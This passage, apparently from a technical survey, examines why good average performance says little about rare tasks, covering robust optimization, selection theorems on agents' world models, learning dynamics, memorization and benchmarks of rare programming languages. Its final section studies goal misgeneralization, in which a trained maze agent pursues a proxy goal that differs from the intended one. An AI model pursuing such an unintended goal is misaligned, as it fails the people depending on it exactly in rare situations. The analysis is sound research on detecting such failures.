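The robust objective made little difference on two of the three tasks when the networks trained until they fitted almost every training example, because the loss on every training group was already close to zero. Stopping training early, a form of *regularization* (limiting how closely a model fits its training data), left errors that the robust objective could shift away from the worst group. With ordinary training, early stopping alone reduced worst-group accuracy to 6.7% for birds and 25.0% for hair colour.

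### When robust training becomes ordinary training

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) helps to explain why robust training often disappoints. It considers classifiers whose answers are simply right or wrong, and an opponent who can reweight individual examples within a divergence ball. The opponent moves weight from right answers to wrong ones, and it doesn't matter which wrong answers receive it. The robust loss therefore depends only on the overall error rate. It ranks classifiers in the same order as the average loss does until the robust loss reaches 100%, where it can no longer separate them.

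The same thing happens with assistants A and B if the opponent reweights individual requests instead of kinds of request. Each assistant has 1,000 failures in a million requests. Raising the weight of every failure 100-fold gives both assistants a CVaR of 10% at the 1% level, which is the average failure rate divided by α. To tell the assistants apart, an evaluator has to first average the failures within each kind of request.

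Hu and colleagues propose restricting the opponent to structured shifts, as group-robust training does. Their first theorem does not cover the graded losses that developers use in training. For these losses, they show that robust training amounts to ordinary training with a loss that penalizes large errors more steeply. The steeper penalty can still help a rare group, as with the typed digits, but it makes the model more sensitive to outliers.

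Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, studied models with more parameters than training examples. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the average.) For a linear model, the argument runs as follows:

1. Each training step changes the parameters by a combination of the training inputs.
2. Reweighting the examples changes the proportions, but the total change is still a combination of the same inputs.
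3. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every example exactly.
4. Any training run that brings the loss to zero must therefore end at the same parameters, whatever weights it used.

Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this with five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. Ordinary, reweighted and group-robust training all produced the same model. They extended the result to very wide neural networks and showed that regularization changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen performance on the training data. This is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that early stopping helped. The theorem assumes that the training examples are fixed and that training continues until the model fits them, so it does not directly cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own new attempts.

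Results from medicine are also discouraging. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) found that no method consistently performed better on patient subpopulations than ordinary training did. Simpler methods, such as sampling the groups equally, typically did better than robust optimization. Some groups were so small that the study could have missed real differences.

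### Robust criteria for language models

Much of the recent work concerns *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Researchers have tried several ambiguity sets. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses KL and Wasserstein balls around the preference data, while *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a total variation ball around the prompts. *TPO* (2026) covers shifts in groups, prompts and preferences together, on the grounds that earlier methods did not. None of these sets corrects systematically wrong preference labels, a limitation noted in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*.

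*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model that takes α as an input. The tail consists of the responses with the lowest reward scores, so a small α should make the model more cautious. Sample answers from Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, followed this pattern. A user could therefore adjust the model's caution without retraining it, but the samples do not establish an upper limit on how often it gives a harmful answer.

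*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied group-robust training to mathematics without group labels. The method sorts problems by how often the model solves them within eight attempts, and updates the groups as the model improves. It then gives more weight to groups with a high average loss, even if they contain few problems. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 14,100 problems. The models' rates of solving test problems within eight attempts were 9.74%, 13.13% and 8.96% higher, in relative terms, than with standard training.

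These gains are averages, so they show that extra weight on hard problems can improve overall performance, not that the worst group reached a particular standard. Grouping by difficulty also mixes a rare kind of problem with others the model finds equally hard. If the model improves on the others, the group's average can rise while the rare kind stays unsolved.

### Labels, small samples and the size of the set

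The group-robust method of Sagawa and colleagues needs a group label for every training example, so someone must identify the relevant groups in advance, such as waterbirds on land. Methods without group labels can mistake outliers, including ones planted by an attacker, for a minority with a high loss, as Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge. They consider their own method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the groups it protects may not be the ones that have suffered discrimination.

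The size of the ball is partly a matter of judgement. If sampling error is the only concern, the radius can shrink as data accumulate. But when the distribution itself may change, *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) notes that the radius may also depend on the decision maker's attitude to risk. If the ball is too small, the deployment distribution may fall outside it, and the guarantee would then not apply. However, *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) finds that once the ball covers the true shift, enlarging it much further can make performance worse.

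Duchi and Namkoong call the choice of divergence and radius an important open question. One suggestion is to tune both on a small sample from a group on which performance is known to be worse than average. In a simulation, 100 examples from one such group were enough to choose a model that also did well on a more extreme group that was absent from the training data.

Performance in small tails is also hard to estimate. In a sample of 10,000 requests, the worst 1% contains 100 requests and the worst 0.01% contains one. Duchi and Namkoong prove that for some divergence balls, cutting the estimation error to a tenth can take 1,000 times as much data, rather than the usual 100, because the robust loss may depend on events that rarely appear in the sample.

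CVaR is therefore more useful for weak groups that nobody has thought to name than for the rare requests in the running example, which an auditor can test directly. The weak groups must still appear many times in the data.

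## What average performance reveals about internal structure

An average gives little information about performance on tasks that carry almost no weight, and no criterion helps with tasks that nobody has thought to test. Knowing the system's internal structure might help with both. If good results on the tested tasks proved that a system contained an accurate model of its world, an evaluator would have some reason to expect sensible behaviour elsewhere. A *selection theorem* proves that any system performing well enough on given tasks must have a certain internal structure.

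Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made an early attempt to link performance to internal structure in 1970 with the *good regulator theorem*, which they summed up as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues point out that the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic rule. That rule could be to take the same action in every situation, which is hardly a model of the system. Newer theorems avoid this problem by requiring competence at many different goals.

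### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues study an agent in an environment with finitely many states, where each action leads to the next state with fixed transition probabilities. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The theorem assumes a regret bound on every goal up to depth n, and the failure rate δ is again measured against the best possible agent.

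The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose that the disk of a badly maintained server fills up in 30% of backups, and call this transition probability p. An examiner can estimate p from the agent's choices alone:

1. Offer the agent two ways to succeed. It can take action A and then run ten backups in which the disk fills up at most r times, or take action B and then run ten in which the disk fills up more than r times.
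2. Record whether the agent starts with A or B.
3. Repeat this for every r from 0 to 10, and note where the agent switches from B to A.

When p is 0.3, the disk has a 38% chance of filling up at most twice in ten backups and a 65% chance of filling up at most three times. A perfect agent therefore starts with B when r is 2 and with A when r is 3. From a switch at that point, the examiner can infer that p lies between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 backups and a switch at 30, the range narrows to 0.296–0.306.

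An imperfect agent may choose the worse option when the two are close, which blurs the switch. The theorem limits the resulting error:

error in p ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each backup uses two sub-goals (running it and seeing the outcome) and the choice between A and B uses one, so 50 backups need a depth of 101. If the agent has a failure rate of 10% at that depth, the estimate is off by at most about seven percentage points. The examiner can repeat the procedure for every transition to recover a *world model*, which here means a table of estimated transition probabilities with a limit on their error.

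### Short-sighted agents and improbable events

The theorem requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal that ends right after the agent's first action without revealing anything about the size of any transition probability. To open a door with one push of a button, an agent has to know which button is more likely to work, but not whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%.

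The error bound also shows why an agent that is competent at long goals may not have learned about improbable events, such as the disk that fills up once in a million backups. For the same agent, with a failure rate of 10% and a depth of 101, the error bound is about 0.015 percentage points. This is about 150 times the probability that the disk fills up, so the agent may act as if it never does.

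In tests of fewer than about 693,000 backups, the best choice is always to bet that the disk will never fill up. A perfect agent would therefore make the same bets as an agent that thought a full disk impossible, and we couldn't distinguish them by their bets. The difference could matter a great deal if a full disk destroyed the only copy of a company's records.

Richens and colleagues also tested agents that broke the theorem's main assumption. They trained the agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This suggested that good average performance might be enough for a model that is accurate on average, at least in a small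 environment.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation and can see the true state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

An agent that chooses at random must have a failure rate below 50%. If it flips a coin between A and B and then carries out its choice as well as possible, it succeeds half the time whatever p is, because exactly one of the two outcomes will occur. No agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, so the coin-flipper always does at least half as well as the best possible agent while knowing nothing about p. For failure rates below 50%, the theorem holds with a looser bound. In the example with 50 backups, a p of 0.3 and a failure rate of 10%, the error limit rises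 from about seven percentage points to about 11.

The extension to hidden states is harder to interpret. In a building where every room looks the same, an agent can't tell where it is, yet the theorem implies that its choices reveal how likely each action is to lead from one room to another. This is possible because the goals refer to the true rooms and have no deadline. The agent can wander at random until it has completed the required trials, so its only informed decision is the first, between A and B. It may reach a goal without noticing. Cifuentes acknowledges that if the goals referred only to what the agent could see, an optimal agent in such a building might not need to know anything about the rooms.

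Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, recover only a model of what the agent will observe. They assume the examiner can repeatedly reset the environment and return the agent to roughly the same situation. That is feasible for software in a test environment, but much less so for an agent that deals with patients or customers.

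### From worst-case to average regret

These results all assume competence at every goal in a set, which an average score cannot establish. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only low average regret and treats each test as a bet.

A test consists of a series of actions and an event that may follow. The agent bets on whether the event will happen and succeeds if it is right. The *margin*, m, is the distance between the event's probability and 50%, so an event with a probability of 75% or 25% has a margin of 0.25. The best possible bet succeeds with probability 0.5 + m. If b is the probability that the agent makes the worse bet, its proportional regret is:

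regret = b × 4m / (1 + 2m)

Suppose the event has a probability of 75% and the agent bets against it 3% of the time. The agent succeeds with probability 0.97 × 0.75 + 0.03 × 0.25, or 73.5%, which is 98% of the best possible 75%. Its regret is therefore 2%. The formula gives the same result, since 4m/(1 + 2m) is 2/3 when m is 0.25, and 2/3 of 3% is 2%.

Nayebi calls this factor c. It grows with the margin, so on any test with a margin of at least 0.25, the probability of a wrong bet is at most the regret divided by 2/3. When the margin is close to zero, we can infer almost nothing about the agent's bets from its regret, because both choices are about equally good.

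Nayebi recovers transition probabilities using either-or goals like those of Richens and colleagues, with the choice between A and B as the bet. The regret is averaged equally over all transitions and all values of r. For each transition, the examiner adds up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than r" to estimate the value of r at which the agent switches. Only values of r near the switch have small margins, and their share shrinks as the number of trials grows. With 10,000 trials per goal and an average regret of 1%, the average error in the transition probabilities is at most about 3.3 percentage points, with about 1.7 points from the limited number of trials and 1.5 from the regret.

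This bounds the average error, so the error on a single transition can still be large. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions (20 × 5 × 20), each of which counts for 0.05% of the average. Suppose an agent makes the wrong bet on every goal for 20 transitions that always happen, and perfect bets for the other 1,980. Its average regret is 1%, so it satisfies the theorem's assumption, but its choices imply that 20 certain events almost never happen.

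### Why the tests need clear-cut answers

For agents that cannot see the true state, Nayebi gives an upper limit on the average probability of a wrong bet on clear-cut tests, meaning those with at least a chosen margin. The limit is the average regret divided by both the clear-cut tests' share of the total weight and a number c that depends on the margin. With a margin of 0.25 and an average regret of 1%, the limit is 15% if clear-cut tests make up 10% of the total weight. If they make up less than 1.5%, the limit exceeds 100% and rules nothing out.

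An evaluation made up of near coin flips would therefore reveal nothing, because every agent would have a regret close to zero. If the same answer is nearly always right, an agent that always gives that answer will also have a low average regret. Suppose an agent always bets that a backup will finish, which is the right bet unless the disk is nearly full. If 0.01% of the tests start with a nearly full disk, where the backup has only a 10% chance of finishing, the agent's regret on those tests is 89%, but its average regret is only 0.009%. Nayebi rules out both kinds of evaluation by assuming that events with a clear "yes" and events with a clear "no" each make up at least a fixed share of the tests.

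Another limitation of simple bets is that they show only which outcome the agent treats as more likely. An agent that puts an event's probability at 51% bets the same way as one that puts it at 99%. Nayebi proves that the examiner generally cannot recover the agent's probabilities from such bets, even if the agent is optimal.

The solution is to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of success, and to repeat this with different lotteries. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of 1%, the mean squared error, which is also an average over tests and situations, is at most 0.0225, so the typical error is at most 15 percentage points.

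### What an agent has to remember

An agent that sees only part of its environment has to remember what it can no longer see. Suppose a robot stands in front of a closed door. Earlier, it saw someone either lock the door or unlock it, but the door looks the same in both cases. The test is whether the door will open when the robot pushes it. The probability that it opens is at least 75% if it was unlocked and at most 25% if it was locked.

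If the robot's memory *merges* the two histories, storing them in the same way, the robot must bet the same way in both. If it bets on "opens" with probability q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q when the door is unlocked and q when it is locked, so it is wrong half the time on average. Since c is 2/3 at a margin of 0.25, merging the two histories gives the robot an average regret of at least one third on this test.

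Nayebi's memory theorem extends this calculation to a distribution of paired histories and tests:

average regret ≥ merged share × c/2

The merged share is the probability that, for a randomly chosen pair of histories and a randomly chosen test, the agent merges the pair and the test calls for clearly opposite bets on the two histories. An agent with low regret can therefore merge only a few pairs of histories that the tests clearly distinguish. It can still merge histories that no test distinguishes.

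### How much weight a block of tests needs

An evaluation usually contains several groups, or blocks, of tests. If a block has weight w, the average regret within it is at most the overall average divided by w, by the same reasoning as in the e/p bound. Applying the memory theorem to the block gives Nayebi's corollary:

merged share in the block ≤ 2 × average regret / (w × c)

With a margin of 0.25 and an average regret of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.03/w. The table applies this to an evaluation with the same weights as the running example.

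| Block | Weight (w) | Ceiling on the merged share (0.03/w) |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 70% | 4.3% |
| Coding | 25% | 12% |
| Medical | 4.99% | 60% |
| Rare, high-stakes | 0.01% | 30,000% |

The ceiling reaches 100% when the block's weight is 3%, so the corollary doesn't constrain the memory for any block with a smaller weight. Sharper distinctions lower this threshold only a little, to 2% as the margin approaches 0.5 and c approaches 1.

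If an agent ignores the rare block, this barely raises its average regret. Merging every pair of histories there, at a margin of 0.25, would add only 0.0033 percentage points. To show that the merged share in that block is at most 10%, the evaluator would have to establish an overall average regret of at most about 0.00033%. If the evaluator tested the block separately and established an average regret of 1% there, the merged share would be at most 3%.

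The corollary that Nayebi describes as selecting for "informational modularity" requires the agent's memory to distinguish certain histories in each block with enough weight. One undivided memory that stored everything would meet this requirement, so the corollary doesn't prove that the agent has separate modules.

Another corollary is that if two agents' average regret approaches zero, and neither stores any distinction that the tests do not require, their memories must match, apart from how they label the contents. This holds only for histories that the evaluation covers. Both agents could lack the same distinction if no test required it, so their agreement would not be evidence about an untested situation.

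### Other routes to the same question

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) find the goals of Richens and colleagues unnatural and instead consider an agent that maximizes a single reward. They measure how much an observer would learn about the environment from seeing the agent's policy, if the observer initially considers all transition probabilities equally plausible. With n states and m actions, an optimal policy provides exactly n log₂ m bits. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full model must specify 1,900 independent probabilities.

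The small number fits the view in *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* that training on reward preserves only what the policy needs. The 46 bits include information about rarely visited states, because an optimal policy has to choose correctly in each of them. But this depends on the policy being exactly optimal. A wrong action in a state that comes up once in a million steps may barely lower average reward, so a slightly worse policy could contain no information about that state. Harwood and colleagues leave such policies to future work.

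In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a regret bound over every goal is unrealistic. They prove that if an agent is not optimal and its choices depend only on the current state and the goal, it will exceed any given regret bound once the goals are deep enough. For such an agent, the examiner therefore cannot keep increasing the depth to get an ever more accurate model. This is consistent with the result of Richens and colleagues, whose bound applies up to a stated depth.

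Lu and colleagues certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. When p is 0.3, the failure rate is 10% and n is 50, the error is at most about four percentage points. This approach suits *bottlenecks*, which are steps that a whole plan depends on, such as logging in. But for an event with a probability of one in a million, the same n gives an error limit of about 1.2 percentage points, more than 10,000 times the event's probability. The algorithm also takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it, so someone must already know that probability.

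*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that isn't told which of several environments it is in. Suppose the same alarm requires opposite responses in two factories. If an agent does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory must distinguish them when the alarm sounds. But how far the agent can fall short of the best possible performance before the paper's theorem stops applying is proportional to the chance of reaching that situation. If the alarm sounds in 0.01% of episodes and a wrong response loses one point, the theorem applies only to agents within 0.00005 points of the best possible score (ignoring any discount for delay). A situation's rarity can therefore weaken the conclusion even when the agent has to do well on every goal in every environment.

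| Result | What the agent must do | What follows | Reach into rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Meet a regret bound on every goal up to depth n | Its choices reveal every transition probability, within an error bound | Can miss improbable transitions |
| Cifuentes | The same, with a failure rate below 50% if it chooses at random | The same, with a looser bound | Can miss improbable transitions |
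| Nayebi, transitions | Have low average regret on either-or goals | The transition probabilities are accurate on average | Any one transition can be completely wrong if its weight is small enough |
| Nayebi, memory | Have low average regret on bets | It merges few histories that call for clearly opposite bets | None for a block with too little weight |
| Harwood and colleagues | Be exactly optimal for one reward | Its policy contains n log₂ m bits about the environment | Covers every state, but only at the exact optimum |
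| Lu and colleagues | Do well on goals built around one transition | Its implied probability for that transition is accurate | Covers only transitions tested individually |
| Yamin and colleagues | Be nearly optimal for every goal in every environment | Its memory separates environments that need different actions | Weakens as the decisive situation becomes rarer |

### Are the goals too artificial?

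Nobody asks an assistant to run ten backups and fill the disk at most three times. The goal is also more complicated than it sounds, because formally it is a choice among 1,024 possible sequences of events. The disk fills up at most three times in 176 of them and more often in the other 848.

Cifuentes shows that simpler goals, in which the agent chooses between two sequences, can be enough. For example, the disk might fill up r times in a row in one sequence and stay clear s times in a row in the other. For agents that don't choose at random, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem. Richens and colleagues also expect many other sets of tasks to work.

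These simpler goals make the assumption easier to meet, but they don't extend the theorems to ordinary benchmarks. A high average on drafting and coding shows that a system is competent at those tasks. Concluding that it also has a world model would require either a proof that those tasks require one or a separate test with suitable goals. Nayebi's estimator could serve as such a test, since it needs only the probability that the agent chooses each option, but a large environment would have an enormous number of transitions to test.

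### Containing a model and using it

If an examiner can work out transition probabilities from an agent's choices, the agent must contain that information in some form, though not necessarily as a table of probabilities or a simulation. For example, an agent might look up each either-or goal in a long list of right answers. The examiner could calculate the probabilities from that list, even though the agent never does.

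Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The same gap appears in work on the good regulator theorem. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* repairs the proof for an optimal regulator that does not randomize unnecessarily. It shows that such a regulator is equivalent to one that works out the system's state and then acts on it, but adds that the regulator need not do this internally.

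The difference matters for rare tasks. An agent that plans with an accurate model might work out what to do in a situation it has never met, whereas the agent with the list would have no entry for it. The two could still give identical answers to every goal in the test, so the performance score alone cannot distinguish them. Researchers with access to the network can look for a difference by changing its internal representation of some fact and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

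An agent could know every transition probability and still be unable to say what would have happened if it had acted differently. Nayebi's proof of this amounts to comparing two machines, each with two buttons and a hidden coin. On the first machine, both buttons win on heads and lose on tails. On the second, one button wins on heads and the other wins on tails. Every button wins half the time, so the two machines have the same transition probabilities. But if someone presses a button and wins, the other button would also have won on the first machine and would have lost on the second.

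A good model doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may know its environment well and still perform badly because it makes mistakes in planning. For example, an assistant might correctly predict the effects of each possible reply to a rare request and still choose a harmful one.

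## How systems trained for the average behave on rare tasks

The e/p bound limits how badly a system with a good average can do on a rare task, but it does not determine how close trained systems come to that limit. Most developers train a system by lowering its average loss over some task distribution. The weights in that distribution affect what the system learns and in what order.

### Why rare tasks come late

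Training changes a network's parameters in small steps, each meant to reduce the average loss. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) model training as independent tasks competing for each step. In their model, a task's influence on a step is its weight times the fraction of the task the network has yet to learn.

Suppose the rare requests in the running example make up 0.01% of the training data, and everything else counts as a single common task. At the start of training, the common task pulls on the network about 10,000 times as hard as the rare one. The two pulls become equal only when the network has learned 99.99% of the common task. By then, according to the model's equations, it has learned about 0.09% of the rare one.

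The time needed to learn a rare task depends on the training algorithm. In the simulations of Liu and colleagues, plain gradient descent took a time roughly proportional to one divided by the task's weight. An algorithm that uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient learned the rare task in about twice the time of the common one, however rare it was. Adam, a widely used algorithm, fell between the two. In a small network trained with Adam, a task that appeared a tenth as often as another took only about twice as long to learn.

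*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to language models. Its hypotheses, as summarized in *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023), are that networks learn discrete skills, or "quanta", that they learn the most useful ones first, and that how often each skill is used falls as a power law down this ranking. Together these would explain why loss falls smoothly as models grow, even if each skill is learned suddenly. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets and found tentative support in language models.

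If networks learned skills strictly in order of frequency, we could infer much more about rare tasks from an average than the e/p bound allows. Suppose the k-th most common skill accounts for 0.61/k² of all requests, and a system fails only where it lacks the skill. The 78th skill then accounts for about 0.01% of requests. A system with an average failure rate of 0.1% must have learned about the 608 most common skills, including the 78th. The auditor in the running example can't use this argument, because nothing on the list is rarer than the high-stakes requests. The assistant would learn to handle them last, so it could fail all of them and still have an average failure rate of only 0.01%.

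Frequency is probably not the only factor that determines when a model learns a task, though. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and other work in which broad training supplied the prerequisites for a narrow skill. A model might therefore learn a rare task made of familiar parts before a common but intricate one.

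### What a system can learn from one example

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) gives a reason to expect that training for the average will sometimes favour rare cases. Many datasets have a *long tail*, a large number of unusual cases that each appear only a few times. A learner *memorizes* an example's label if it predicts that label after training on the example but probably would not have done so otherwise. Feldman argues that a learner may have to memorize the labels of these rare cases to get close to the best possible average performance.

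Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples drawn from a distribution in which common kinds make up 80% and 2,000 rare kinds make up 0.01% each. On average, about 736 of the rare kinds appear exactly once, 736 never appear, and 528 appear more than once. If no kind offers any clue about another, a learner that ignores the kinds that appear once has no basis for predicting the 7.4% of future cases that belong to them, which is far too many to keep its average error low.

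Some examples that appear only once in the training data are mistakes. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorization research, notes that a mislabelled example looks the same during training as a useful rare one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorization can hurt performance when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets.

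Feldman's argument depends on rare kinds having a large combined weight. The 736 kinds matter to the average because there are so many of them. A single rare kind with the same weight adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the error, so a system trained for the average gains little by getting it right. Memorization also cannot help with the 736 kinds that never appeared.

### Estimating the weight of what never appeared

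One can estimate how likely the next example is to be of an unseen kind, even without knowing what the unseen kinds are. The *Good–Turing estimate* of this probability is the share of examples so far whose kind has appeared exactly once. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and Good published it in 1953.

For instance, ten requests might consist of four letters, three bug fixes, a poem, a tax question and a question about an allergy. Three of the ten are the only ones of their kind, so the estimated chance that the next request will be of a new kind is 30%. This is because any of the ten could equally well have come last, and the last request would have been new only if it was the poem, the tax question or the allergy question. The chance of that is about three in ten, and the chance for the next request should be similar.

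In Feldman's setting, 736 of the 10,000 examples are the only ones of their kind, which gives an estimate of 7.4%. The true weight of the missing kinds is 736 × 0.01%, also 7.4%. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) calls this weight the *missing mass*. For N independent examples from the same distribution, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a limit on the error that holds with probability at least 1 − γ:

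error ≤ 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

At 95% confidence, the limit is about five percentage points for 10,000 examples and half a point for a million. Lowering it to 0.01 points, the weight of the rare requests, would take about 2.6 billion examples. For the ten requests above, the limit exceeds 100%, so the 30% is only a rough guess. Even a precise estimate gives only the combined weight of everything missing, not which kinds are missing or how a system would handle them.

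In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will get arbitrary facts wrong, such as birthdays, that it cannot work out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, roughly 20% of the birthdays that people might ask about never appeared. A base model, which has only been trained to predict text, should then get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid these errors by declining to answer, but it can't supply the missing dates. On rare tasks that call for reasoning, however, a system may be able to work out the answer from what it learned elsewhere.

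### The same task in common and rare versions

Tests of reasoning on rare tasks need to separate rarity from difficulty. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) did this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How" becomes "Ipx". A shift of 13 is common online for hiding spoilers, while a shift of 12 is rare. A program that decodes one can be made to decode the other by changing a single number.

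Early language models did much better on the common versions of several tasks than on the rare ones. Their accuracy also depended on how likely the correct answer was. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, although the cipher works the same way in both cases.

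In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, and found that much of the gap had closed. o1 scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9% when using the second letter, a much rarer task, though it used far more tokens on the rare version. Differences in accuracy returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was more accurate at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

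Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight newer models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 textbook probability problems and 59% on 20 counterintuitive ones, on which GPT-5.4 Thinking scored highest at 84%. The counterintuitive problems may simply be harder, so comparing famous puzzles with disguised versions of them is a better test of the effect of familiarity. The models solved nearly all the famous puzzles, but their performance fell by more than 20% on average when the puzzles were reworded without changing the mathematics.

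One problem changed the mathematics as well. In the Monty Hall puzzle, one of three doors hides a car and the other two hide sheep. A contestant picks a door, the host opens another to reveal a sheep, and the contestant should then switch to have the best chance of winning the car. In the altered version, the contestant wants one particular sheep, and the host, who can't tell the two sheep apart, reveals the other one. The contestant should now stay, because the door first picked hides the wanted sheep with probability two thirds. Several models answered that the contestant should switch.

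### Rare programming languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems for *EsoLang-Bench* and asked models to solve them in Python and in very unusual languages, such as Brainfuck and Shakespeare. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, lists about 685,000 projects under Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of the unusual languages, even with worked examples or five rounds of feedback.

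In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) then gave six models a workspace where they could edit files and run their programs any number of times. The table compares the results with scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in popular Python projects.

| Agent | SWE-Bench Verified | Mean over four rare languages | Brainfuck alone |
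|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.2% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% | 5.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% | 5.0% |

The six agents score within seven points of one another on ordinary Python projects, but differ by up to 88 points on the rare languages. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 look similar from their Python scores alone, yet Sonnet solved almost six times as many problems in the rare languages.

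GPT-5.4 solved 2.5% of the Brainfuck problems with a single attempt and no tools, and 98.8% with tools. It improved mostly by writing Python instead. Like Claude Opus 4.6, it wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, then tested the output and corrected the Python. When the researchers required the agents to write Brainfuck directly, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29, and Opus from 64 to 27. Broad training therefore helped with a rare task mostly through a common skill, writing Python.

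A written description of this strategy did not help weaker agents. With a library of helper code, Sonnet solved 64 Brainfuck problems, up from 12, but Haiku solved only 7, up from 4. Rarer languages were also not consistently harder. Whitespace has far fewer projects on GitHub than Brainfuck, yet every agent scored at least as well on Whitespace.

Mathematics provides more evidence of transfer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in a single attempt in May 2026. The model could not have memorized a solution that nobody had found. A task's low weight in training is therefore a poor reason to assume that a capable model will fail at it.

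The programming results are strong evidence that current models can adapt to rare tasks with quick, reliable feedback, but weaker evidence about tasks without it. An agent writing Brainfuck can run its program to see whether it works, while an assistant advising someone in an emergency can't find out whether its advice is wrong before it does harm.

### When the rare cases reveal the wrong goal

A system can also fail on rare tasks that it has the skill to do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Their main example is a simulated mouse that earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" is then a *proxy goal*, which leads to the same behaviour as the true goal except in the rare mazes where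 the cheese is elsewhere. The researchers call those mazes *distinguishing levels*.

Training never finds a perfect policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it finds one whose average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the best possible. They prove that if distinguishing levels have a training weight of at most ε, some policy that meets this condition pursues the proxy goal in every level. The reasoning is the same as for the e/p bound. Heading for the corner loses no points in ordinary mazes, and even total failure in the distinguishing levels lowers the average score by no more than their weight.

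If the weight and the slack are both 1%, a mouse that ignores the cheese can count as near-optimal. If the cheese is always away from the corner in deployment, that mouse may never find any. The theorem shows only that such a policy can get good training results. Whether training produces it depends on which of the many near-optimal policies training tends to find.

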